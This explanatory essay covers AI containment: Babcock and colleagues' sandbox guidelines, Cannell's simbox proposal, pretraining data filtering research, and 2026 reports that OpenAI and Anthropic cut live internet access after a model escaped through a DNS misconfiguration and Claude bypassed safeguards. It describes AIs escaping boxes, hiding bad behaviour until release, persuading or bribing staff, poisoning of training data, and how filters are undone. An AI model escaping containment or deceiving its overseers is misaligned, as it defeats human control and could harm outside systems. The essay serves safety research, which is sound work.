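Defenders of containment also worry about the burden it places on developers. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues wrote that the boxes proposed so far seemed too burdensome for a competitive AGI project. They argued that less burdensome boxes could still reduce the risk, but they had a more modest goal than the one Vinge had called impractical.

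### A box for testing

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, largely agree with Vinge and Yudkowsky, writing that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety". They want it for the period when developers are still building and testing an AGI with better protections of its own, such as value learning and corrigibility. Value learning means programming the AGI to learn what people value and to further it. Corrigibility means programming it to help its creators find and fix its bugs, or at least not to resist them. An AGI with both would not need a container, but developers are very unlikely to get both right on the first try, and they need somewhere safe to study the attempts that fail.

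The useless-or-leaks argument has less force against a box used for testing, provided that the testers can trust the results. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AGI that knows about a test will probably try to pass it, even if it lacks the property being tested. Several of their six requirements for a container are therefore meant to keep test results reliable. For example, the AGI must not be able to remove the tripwires that shut it down, or even inspect them closely. Any randomness in a test must come from a number that the developers chose, so that they can rerun the test and reproduce any odd behaviour.

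They use a video game to show how a routine test could go wrong. Suppose a developer trains a very capable AI to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. The AI explores everything the game allows, including its bugs. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, which makes it possible to set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the score field. If the software that reports the score to the AI can handle larger numbers, the AI has a reason to look for flaws in the computer that runs the game. It could end up running code on a server and, depending on the server's setup, might discover the internet. The AI would have left the game in pursuit of a higher score, even though the developer never gave it a goal of escaping.

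Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found critical ones from the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtual-machine product they looked at. They saw no reason to think that any of these products could hold a smarter-than-human AI. They propose combining several different mechanisms, so that the AI has to break one before it can start on the next, and adding an alarm that gives the developers a chance to shut it down in between.

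Suppose a container has three layers and the AI has a 10% chance of breaking each one before the alarm stops it. If the layers fail independently, its chance of getting through all three is $0.1^3 = 0.001$, a hundredth of its chance against a single layer. If one flaw opens all three, perhaps because they share an operating system, the chance could be as high as 10%, which is why the 2017 guidelines recommend dissimilar mechanisms. Against an AI with a 90% chance at each layer, three independent layers fail about 73% of the time, so layering helps very little against an AI that usually succeeds at each layer.

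An AI can also get past several layers at once through its output. An image might contain an attack on the software that displays it, or a message might persuade an operator to do something dangerous. Babcock and colleagues suggest that developers should not let an untrusted AGI hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence, and that at a still higher level, people should handle even its log files with great care.

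### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues divide containment mechanisms into three classes according to what they cost the developer:

- Light containment costs about as much as developing and using a software library. An off-button within easy reach costs even less.
- Medium containment noticeably reduces the AI's performance or makes it harder to develop.
- Heavy containment severely reduces the AI's performance or usefulness, or makes it much harder to develop. An example is allowing the AI to answer only a few multiple-choice questions.

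They thought that the AGI research of 2016 needed only light containment, and that researchers were unlikely to adopt anything heavier. They expected light containment to be inadequate for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself. Earlier work had focused on heavy mechanisms, which may allow theoretical guarantees against particular kinds of weakness. They knew of no research into which lighter mechanisms were most effective.

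On this scale, Adler's air-gapped data centre would be heavy containment, while blocking only a model's outgoing requests is probably light or medium, depending on how much the model's work relied on them.

A box also needs to be convenient, because a medium container that researchers leave on may well protect more than a heavy one they bypass. Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers would use a container until they ran into a limitation, and that somebody would then break a security feature to get around it. They expected this if the container didn't work with the researchers' usual tools or was too annoying to configure. They therefore advised builders to give prototypes to AI researchers and find out what got in their way.

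### Raising an AI that knows nothing about us

These containers have to hold an AI that may know a great deal about computers. Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposes keeping the AI ignorant of computers. Developers would raise AI agents in a simulation sandbox, or simbox, and test whether the agents care about others.

The developer first builds the simulated world. The simplest version could be a text adventure in which a language model describes what each agent sees and the results of its actions. A more complex one might resemble the building game Minecraft, and the most complex would look like the Matrix. Cannell would set most of these worlds in a low-technology past or a fantasy land where magic replaces technology. A spell could destroy a city or raise the dead, so the developer could see what an agent does with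 that kind of power without revealing to it that computers exist.

The agents enter this world knowing nothing about ours and learn from what happens to them there. They have no words for computation or simulation. Cannell compares them to an Einstein or von Neumann raised in a village around 400 BC, who he thinks would at best become a Plato, and more probably a farmer. On this view, an agent whose design is capable of superhuman intelligence can still be harmless because it lacks the knowledge to use that intelligence against us.

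The developer then tests the agents by making them cooperate and compete to survive, and some become powerful. In one of Cannell's scenarios, the winner can give up its life to revive all the other agents, or let them stay dead and rule the simulated world forever. Human judges score the choice and can inspect the agent's thoughts. The scores never go back into the simulation, so the agents cannot learn to please the judges. If an agent looks risky and has little to offer, the developer may let only its score out of the box.

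The developer uses the scores to improve the design and tests it again, in larger worlds and with more capable agents. The tests are meant to find a good design, which for Cannell mainly means the agent's architecture and the mechanisms that make it care about others. The developer waits until a design has passed before training a new AI of that design on real-world data and releasing it. Unlike Chalmers's leakproof singularity, Cannell's box is needed only until the design passes.

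Cannell concedes that a moderately superhuman AI could be difficult to contain in a simbox if it had absorbed much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation, and he says developers shouldn't try. Knowing about the simulation would also spoil the tests, since an AI that knows it is being judged has a reason to behave well. He worries about agents inventing religions for a similar reason. An agent that expects a reward after death might be kind only to earn it, and the judges would learn little about its design. Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* is mostly sympathetic to the proposal, but Bayesian Investor sees this worry as a sign that Cannell overestimates how closely AIs will resemble humans, and doubts that a simulation could support a large enough population for such religions.

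One commenter, lukehmiles, argued that any curious and capable agent will eventually probe its simulation, just as people discovered gunpowder by investigating the smallest inconsistencies of the physical world and players found programming errors in *Super Mario World*. Cannell replied that the early worlds would be low-tech and would not run for enough generations to have a scientific revolution. Later ones could detect anomalies automatically and, in the worst case, rewind time. Bayesian Investor was fairly confident that researchers could stop agents from breaking out if that was their top priority, but moderately worried about what would happen once they traded containment off against other goals.

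A secure simbox could still give a misleading result. The AI that people eventually use will have learned about computers, human weaknesses and perhaps simboxes, which the tested agents knew nothing about. The scores are informative only if good behaviour carries over from the ignorant agents to the knowledgeable one. The size of the simulated world also matters. According to Bayesian Investor, a small village is probably enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but developers would need a larger world to see how an agent treats outsiders. An agent in a world with few resources might be less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world seems to offer vast resources, the agent may try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation cannot run.

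### The price of one more training run

Cannell argues that all this need not cost much. Suppose a developer needs $N$ training runs to arrive at a good design, and each run costs $c$. Without a simbox, the last of these runs produces the finished AI, and the total is $Nc$. With a simbox, all $N$ runs take place inside it, and the developer then does one more on real-world data, for a total of $(N+1)c$. The added cost, as a share of the original, is

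$$\frac{(N+1)c - Nc}{Nc} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

The simbox adds 5% to the cost if $N$ is 20 and doubles it if $N$ is 1. Cannell expects the increase to be small because he thinks most of the cost of developing advanced AI comes from many exploratory runs and researchers' salaries. He also thinks simulating the world costs little compared with running the agents.

The share is much higher for a developer who experiments on small models and then does one large run. Suppose the small experiments together cost a quarter as much as the large run. If the design has to pass a full-size test in the box, the developer pays for the large run twice, and the total cost rises by $1/1.25$, or 80%.

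Cannell also estimated that the extra run would cost less than $10 million. He assumed that an AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, which he put at $10^{16}$ operations per second, and that it has to learn for the equivalent of 30 years, or about $10^9$ seconds. The total is $10^{25}$ operations. A 2022 graphics processor could perform up to $10^{15}$ operations per second, so the run would take one chip about 300 years, or 300 chips about one year. At $10 million, that works out to about $3.80 per chip-hour.

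That price is optimistic because it is based on chips working at full speed throughout. Cannell explains why they might not. A graphics processor can do about a thousand calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, and a brain-like network needs to fetch data constantly, so a single such agent could leave the chip idle more than 99% of the time. To avoid this, Cannell proposes running many agents at once that share most of their memories and skills. Bayesian Investor expected enormous practical difficulties in combining that with tests of genuinely different agents. Slow chips would not change the $1/N$ share, however, because they would raise the cost of boxed and open runs by the same proportion.

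### Who makes the data?

The calculation also assumes that a training run costs the same inside the box as outside. Beren disputed this in the discussion under Cannell's post. Current models are quick to train because human civilisation has already produced their data. A sealed world can't use that data, since it is full of information about humans, machine learning and simulations. The developer would have to reproduce the process that generates such data by having many simulated agents live in the world for years of simulated time. Beren thought the effort would be closer to simulating a civilisation than to simulating one agent.

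Let $D$ be the cost of producing the data for a sealed world. If all the designs can share them, the total becomes $D + (N+1)c$, and the added share is

$$\frac{D}{Nc} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

With $N = 20$ and data that cost as much as ten training runs, the simbox adds 55% instead of 5%. Beren accepted that developers might build one master world and reuse it. But they would also want to test their designs on many datasets and starting conditions, and each new dataset would raise $D$.

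Another participant, janus, made the related point that evolution and thousands of years of culture have already put knowledge and ways of thinking into human text, and a model like GPT-3 benefits from this when it learns to predict the text. An agent that starts from nothing has to make up for it with more computation, unless someone finds a much more efficient way to learn.

Cannell replied that the agents need no dataset apart from their own experience. He expected an AGI to need about 20 years of it, which many copies learning in parallel could gather about 100 times faster, in roughly ten weeks. As evidence he cited VPT, a system that reached expert level in Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of human play. VPT is an awkward example because it learned largely from videos of people playing, the kind of ready-made human data that Beren said a sealed world would lack. Cannell added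 that the box needs to exclude only modern knowledge and anything else that doesn't belong in the simulated world. Writers could supply that world with histories, books and a system of magic. Perhaps a thousand volunteers could each spend a couple of weeks there talking to an agent to teach it language. He admitted that nobody had done this yet, and that existing systems might learn too slowly for it to work.

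The main dispute is over how quickly an AI learns from experience. Cannell estimated that GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of about 5,000 years of human experience. If the agents in a simbox needed that much, his hundredfold speed-up would still leave the developer waiting 50 years. GPT-3 trained in months because its text already existed and the hardware could process long stretches of it at once. An agent in a simulated world has to act and then wait for the world to respond before acting again. Running more copies in parallel gathers more experience in total, but each copy still has to go through its own experience one step at a time.

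Cannell's low estimate therefore depends on developers building AGI the way he expected in 2022, as a brain-like learner that needs only a human lifetime's experience and practises in increasingly complex games. He told Beren to forget language models, and he thought it unlikely that the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, would reach AGI in its existing form. Beren's objection depends on AGI coming from systems that need far more data than a person does, so that free human text gives an open project a large head start. Leading developers still begin by pretraining on a static corpus, which fits Beren's assumption better. A model pretrained this way already knows what a computer is, so it fails Cannell's entry requirement before it is boxed.

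Developers can therefore follow the order of Cannell's steps, testing a design in a closed setting before giving it more access, without raising a civilisation from scratch. They could filter modern knowledge out of real text, or let a model practise on cached copies of the web. Either would reduce $D$ considerably, though the second gives up the ignorance that Cannell relied on for safety.

### The conditions

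Each of these defences covers only some systems and uses. The limit on capability is the hardest to apply, because developers run tests partly to find out how capable a system is. Babcock and colleagues therefore want a container that stays secure even if the AGI is significantly more intelligent than its developers expected. Their guidelines distinguish a soft takeoff, in which AGI improves gradually and developers can learn about it through experiments, from a hard takeoff, in which its abilities increase suddenly. In a hard takeoff, a system could be within the limit when a test starts and exceed it before the test ends.

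| Condition | What has to be true | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI cannot defeat all the layers of the box before someone stops it; prospects are better for early systems than for vastly superhuman ones | Babcock and colleagues; Chalmers |
| Knowledge | The AI has not learned about computers, simulations or the people running the test | Cannell |
| Task | Developers use the box to study a system or compare designs, and do not rely on it to make a finished product safe | Babcock and colleagues; Cannell |
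| Duration | The box has to hold only until developers have built an AI with more robust protections | Babcock and colleagues |
| Checkable output | Only a score, a verifiable proof or an answer that a filter has accepted leaves the box | Cannell for scores; paulfchristiano for proofs; Melo and colleagues for filters |

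## Does training on internet data already defeat containment?

Training on internet data weakens containment but does not necessarily defeat it. Leading models fail Cannell's knowledge condition before anyone puts them in a box, because the web text they learn from describes computers, simulations and people. Learning from a static corpus does not give a model access to the internet, but it can teach the model things that make a box weaker. How much weaker depends on what the model has learned, which developers can partly control.

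### Learning from the web without reaching it

A model learning from saved web pages can't request a page that the crawler missed. In a 2021 discussion that tgb started, one commenter thought boxing hardly meant anything for GPT-3 and added that no text does anything strange unless someone reads it.

The same commenter named two outlets that would matter for much more powerful systems: bugs in video games, as in the *Super Mario Brothers* example, and log files, which an AI could use to persuade the engineers who read them to connect it to the internet. Both outlets exist whatever the training data, although a model trained only on Latin poetry would be poorly equipped to use them.

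Training on open data lets outsiders influence a model, because anyone can publish a page for a crawler to copy. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in every size of model they tested.

tgb had asked why a model that gains nothing from threats or deceit in the box would start using them later. Charlie Steiner replied that developers will want systems that model the world, and that such a system could work out that it was in a box and plan accordingly. It might behave well until it saw the answer to a mathematical problem that would have been impractical to solve during training. tgb disagreed, arguing that training penalises failed escape attempts and gives a model no reason to prepare for one. Donald Hobson answered that training selects only for behaviour during training, so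 it can't distinguish a system that always behaves well from one that does so only until it gets out. He thought it was unsettled which kinds of training have this problem. Steiner's scenario requires a system that knows what a box is, and text on the web explains that at length.

### How much does knowledge weaken a box?

Cannell argued about this with a critic of his simbox, who expected AGI to resemble a large language model trained on a giant body of text that nobody had selected by hand. That text would therefore include plenty about programming computers and manipulating people. The critic's best guess was that containment would fail because the model would convince a staff member that internet access would help some project, or would bribe or blackmail them.

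Cannell thought escape was nearly impossible if the AI didn't know what a lab or the internet was. He agreed that a model trained on the internet could be very hard to contain, and this was part of his own argument, because he thought a system that is hard to contain is hard to test, and developers who can't test their designs are unlikely to succeed. He and his critic disagreed about whether developers could be expected to train on anything else. The critic saw economic incentives pushing everyone towards web text and asked how anybody could prevent it. Cannell replied that momentum in the wrong direction is no argument against changing course. He also said that training only a language module on the internet was not dangerous by itself, and that he worried about projects building agents with full web access.

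The critic has been right so far about how developers train. But "very hard to contain" is vague, and neither of them put a number on it. If an AI has a 10% chance of getting through each of the three independent layers in the earlier container, it escapes 0.1% of the time. If knowledge of computers raises its chance to 30% per layer, it escapes 2.7% of the time, so the container is 27 times as likely to fail but still usually holds. Nobody has measured these chances for a real model, and they would differ from layer to layer. For example, knowing how virtual machines fail helps an AI attack one but doesn't help it cross an air gap, except perhaps by helping it persuade someone to connect a cable.

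### Deleting a subject from the corpus

Knowledge restriction means removing material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers have mostly tried this on knowledge about biological and other weapons, because they were worried about people misusing models rather than models escaping. Their experiments still show how well the technique works.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

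1. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Over 90% of documents passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier read the documents that contained two or more of the terms and decided which to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training run and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Their weaker filter used the classifier only in the final phase. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions and with a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. Guessing scores about 25% in both formats.

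| Training data | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Weapons-related biology, options rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. They kept about half of their lead over chance in multiple choice, where a model can sometimes find the right answer without knowing the subject. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, but some clues may remain. General ability hardly changed. The apparent gain from the weaker filter comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence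 that filtering improves a model.

Building and running the filter took little compute, even with the classifier in both phases. It used $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% of the $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ used for training. O'Brien and colleagues published the work in 2026 at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Its main weakness as evidence about frontier models is that these models were small and deliberately undertrained. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the questions in the standard test.

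Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then pretrained a model from scratch. They disclosed only that it was of "medium" size. Its score on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because

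$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33.$$

The absolute difference is 2.9 percentage points, in a model that knew little about the subject to begin with. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss, but the mathematics results were noisy.

A developer can't assume that a filter with a good test score will work on the training corpus. Chen and colleagues compared six ways to recognise harmful documents, using examples written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, did best but cost too much to run on the whole corpus. When they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic examples.

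### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted the models to keep their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A classifier marks the tokens to filter, so a page on growing vegetables in water that mentions *salmonella* once stays in the corpus with only a few words filtered. In one version, the model still reads the marked words but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

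They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a slowdown:

$$s = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, removing whole documents gave an $s$ of about 30, and replacing tokens gave an $s$ of over 7,000.

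The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, deserves some caution because it seems to depend on extending the trend line below the smallest model. In this kind of training, computation grows roughly with the square of model size. The largest model was about 30 times the size of the smallest, so the computation differed by a factor of only about 900.

The other results support the same conclusion, though. On two sets of medical exam questions the filtered models scored around chance, and one of them told a user that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their knowledge of biology declined slightly, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text can make up for this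 in large models, but it somewhat weakens everything else they learn.

The effect of removing data also has to last. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and no worse for other proteins. The lost ability came back when they trained the models further on the removed sequences, which cost $47 to $79 in computing time in the most expensive case.

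They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had presented the filter as unusually durable because their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, while earlier methods failed within a few hundred. The filter can be both more durable than earlier methods and cheap to undo, since 10,000 steps of retraining still costs little. The $100 estimate also assumes that somebody already has suitable text to retrain on. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle, and note that their dataset and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. Outsiders can't retrain a model if its developer keeps the weights private. But the developer could undo its own filter by accident, for instance by later training the model on tasks full of the material it had removed.

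### A compartment for each subject

Filtering the training data produces one model with one set of gaps, so a developer that wants a boxed model without some subject and a trusted model with it has to pretrain two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method called GRAM that avoids this by giving the network a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. The model learns from general text in the usual way. During training on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology neurons change. The developer can later delete those neurons, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

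Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports tests that Anthropic and the research company AE Studio ran on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering at every size. With four compartments, each on or off, one training run gave $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model. One compartment held cybersecurity knowledge, so this experiment comes closest to testing the removal of what an AI would need to know to break out of a sandbox. But the evaluation measured how well the model predicted text about each subject, not what it could do. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

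A similar method works better when text is mislabelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports an attempt to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia by setting aside some neurons for biology and then deleting them. This gave a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than either of two data filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth sciences. Unlabelled biology text still changed mainly the neurons set aside for biology, so deleting them removed much of what a filter would have missed.

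How much companies filter their training data in practice is hard to establish. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found an implementation of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies could easily afford such filtering but "don't really tell you anything". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from a new model's corpus, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

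### The 150 million tokens that remain

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, of which 0.1% is unwanted, and a filter that catches 99% of the unwanted part. The filter misses

$$15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^{8}$$

tokens, or 150 million. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is 150,000 documents.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by retraining them twice over on a collection of about 150 million tokens. The leftovers in this example would be as large as that whole collection. They would do less harm per token, because they would make up only one token in 100,000 of the corpus, whereas the attackers trained on nothing else. But the model would still have seen the subject.

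To leave only a million unwanted tokens, a filter could miss no more than one in 15,000. Catching more unwanted text usually means removing more harmless text too. The corpus contains a thousand times more harmless text than unwanted text, so wrongly removing 1% of the harmless text would lose 150 billion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties of filtering at this scale.

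Filters miss some dangerous material, and whether that matters may depend on the size of the model. So far, filtering has reduced the targeted skills more in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples that slipped through. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

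### Working out what is missing

Even a perfect filter removes only what the documents state. In a 2023 discussion of the ChatGPT plugins, one participant proposed training an AI on data that leaves out humans and computers. Another objected that the AI might deduce the existence of both from everything else. The first thought this depended on what the AI was for, since an AI that designs landscapes or board games needs few clues about its makers.

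Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this kind of inference on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, code names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction to a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement revealed which city a code name stood for. One distance only places a city somewhere on a circle, but several distances from different places determine its location. After training, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and name a food people eat there, without seeing the statements again or writing out any reasoning.

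The result was unreliable. In another task, the models had to infer mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, which suggests that this kind of inference improves with capability.

GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to infer which code name referred to the city. A developer who deletes every mention of its own sandbox software but keeps thousands of books about operating systems leaves a similar gap for a model to fill. Deleting all material on computing would leave the model far less to connect. An intermediate case is a model that learns a subject from scraps. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from the occasional phrases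 quoted in them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passed a filter. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains why no filter can rule this out in general. Let $\mathcal{D}_H$ be the harmful documents and $\Theta$ the weights after training. If the filter removes every harmful document, then

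$$I(\mathcal{D}_H; \Theta) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The weights then carry no trace of the particular documents that the filter removed. They may still support the harmful task, because harmless documents can teach the same skills. Similarly, someone who has never seen a guide to picking locks, but who understands how locks work, has most of what they need.

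The paper also qualifies the evidence from *Deep Ignorance*. Its researchers rearranged the weights of the unfiltered model without changing its answers, and afterwards it took longer to retrain than the filtered one. A model may therefore relearn a subject slowly partly because of how its weights are arranged, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing.

### Search tools put the knowledge back

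A model can also use information in its prompt that was missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. An additional safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, stopped the models from using the abstracts, but it failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model trained without a dangerous ability may still acquire it through online retrieval tools.

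O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could look up the same information without a model, so the model would add little. That makes misuse somewhat less worrying, but it doesn't help with containment, where the concern is what the model itself would do. A model that has never read about flaws in virtual machines can still look them up in a public database if its browser can reach one. Restricting what a model knows therefore works only while the developer also controls what it can access. If the developer replaces the live web with a stored copy, that copy needs the same filter as the training data.

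This dependence can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge out of the model and supply it from a database only when a trusted person is using the model. A developer testing a boxed model could similarly give it only the reference material for each task.

### What a box would need to withhold

Nobody in these experiments tried to make a model easier to contain. Chen and colleagues suggest moving toward this by filtering out AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford propose removing material on how researchers monitor models, including their tests that give models fake opportunities to misbehave. They expect their results to carry over but have not tested this.

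Facts of this kind are good targets for filtering, because few customers need them and they appear in a small share of documents. Filtering may work less well against a tendency to look for a way out. O'Brien and colleagues studied models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that the filtering did not reliably make the models harder to turn toxic. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which don't depend on such knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

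Computing is the broad domain that would matter most for a sandbox. Removing it would probably work, but the model then couldn't program, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. Removing a narrower set of skills may also be hard. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, and finding a flaw in a sandbox takes much the same skills as finding one in a customer's code.

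## Can a leading model be trained without live internet access?

A programming model has to know about computers, so containing it during training depends mainly on limiting what it can access. OpenAI says a leading model can be trained without live internet access, and it has trained its frontier models this way since 1 October 2026. Pretraining never needed a connection, so the change affects reinforcement learning and evaluation.

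### Live access went first, and the pause came later

According to the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, OpenAI had already removed live internet access and built the offline world before 20 September, when a model found a way out of it. Campbell wrote on 23 October that OpenAI "will no longer allow" frontier models to access the internet during training, though this wording sounds as if the rule began that day.

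Before the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's practice was looser. In its account of the incident, OpenAI wrote that it disabled internet access "for some tasks". It also let models install software packages through Artifactory, a service it hosted on its own network. Programming tasks often require such packages, so even a sandbox without a browser may need a connection to another machine.

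After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided task by task what could resume. The post also describes isolating "higher-risk and untrusted workloads" from the internet. By 20 September, the restriction covered all frontier models during training.

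The model that escaped on 20 September exploited a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI does not plan to resume training the model that escaped.

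OpenAI already had a box when the escape happened. It accepted a second interruption to its most valuable work to repair that box, though it could have concluded that boxing didn't work and gone back to live access with more monitoring.

### Inside the offline world

OpenAI's models train on saved web pages and simulated versions of the internet, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026). The models keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating software by clicking and typing. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI blocks contact with everything except approved agents, so the models can't reach live websites.

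Suppose a training task asks when a particular bridge opened. The model's query goes to an index on the developer's machines instead of a search company, and if the model requests a page the developer never saved, it should get an error. The model still has to choose its search words, decide which result to trust and recognise when it has the answer. The developer wants to reward these decisions, and the score can be the same as on the live web.

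According to Diario TI, OpenAI isolates this environment with restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity checks, traffic filters and divisions within the network, along with systems that stop a run when they detect dangerous activity. Babcock and colleagues recommended a similar layering of different mechanisms in 2017.

OpenAI gives two reasons for working offline. The first is that training and most testing don't need the internet, since models can practise browsing on saved pages. The second is risk. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access", given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. The second reason could justify the policy even if the first is partly wrong, because a developer might accept a somewhat worse browsing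 agent to reduce the chance that an unfinished model breaks into somebody's server.

OpenAI intends to keep the policy until better safeguards justify wider access, but Diario TI points out that the company has not specified which improvements would be enough. OpenAI's reasoning implies that they would be in alignment, monitoring and infrastructure security, but without a threshold for any of these, an outsider could not tell whether it had restored access too early. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports OpenAI's stated requirement that it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". A future system that lets models visit an approved list of sites could satisfy that requirement.

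On 18 November, containment was still part of OpenAI's approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns different controls to different stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Offline isolation belongs to the research stage, and customers can still connect the finished model to the web.

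### Anthropic restricted evaluations

Anthropic acted two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, but its restriction covers different work. Infocom says broadly that Anthropic limited its newest models' access to the open internet. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* specifies that Anthropic, in a report on 9 October, said it had expanded its restrictions on live access across internal evaluations, ended some public evaluations or moved them offline, and updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour.

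| | Anthropic, 9 October | OpenAI, 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Removing or fixing environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions; no general ban on live access in The Tribune's account | No live internet access for frontier models |
| Evaluation | Live access restricted across internal evaluations | Most evaluation takes place offline |
| How long it lasts | Until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable | Until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate |

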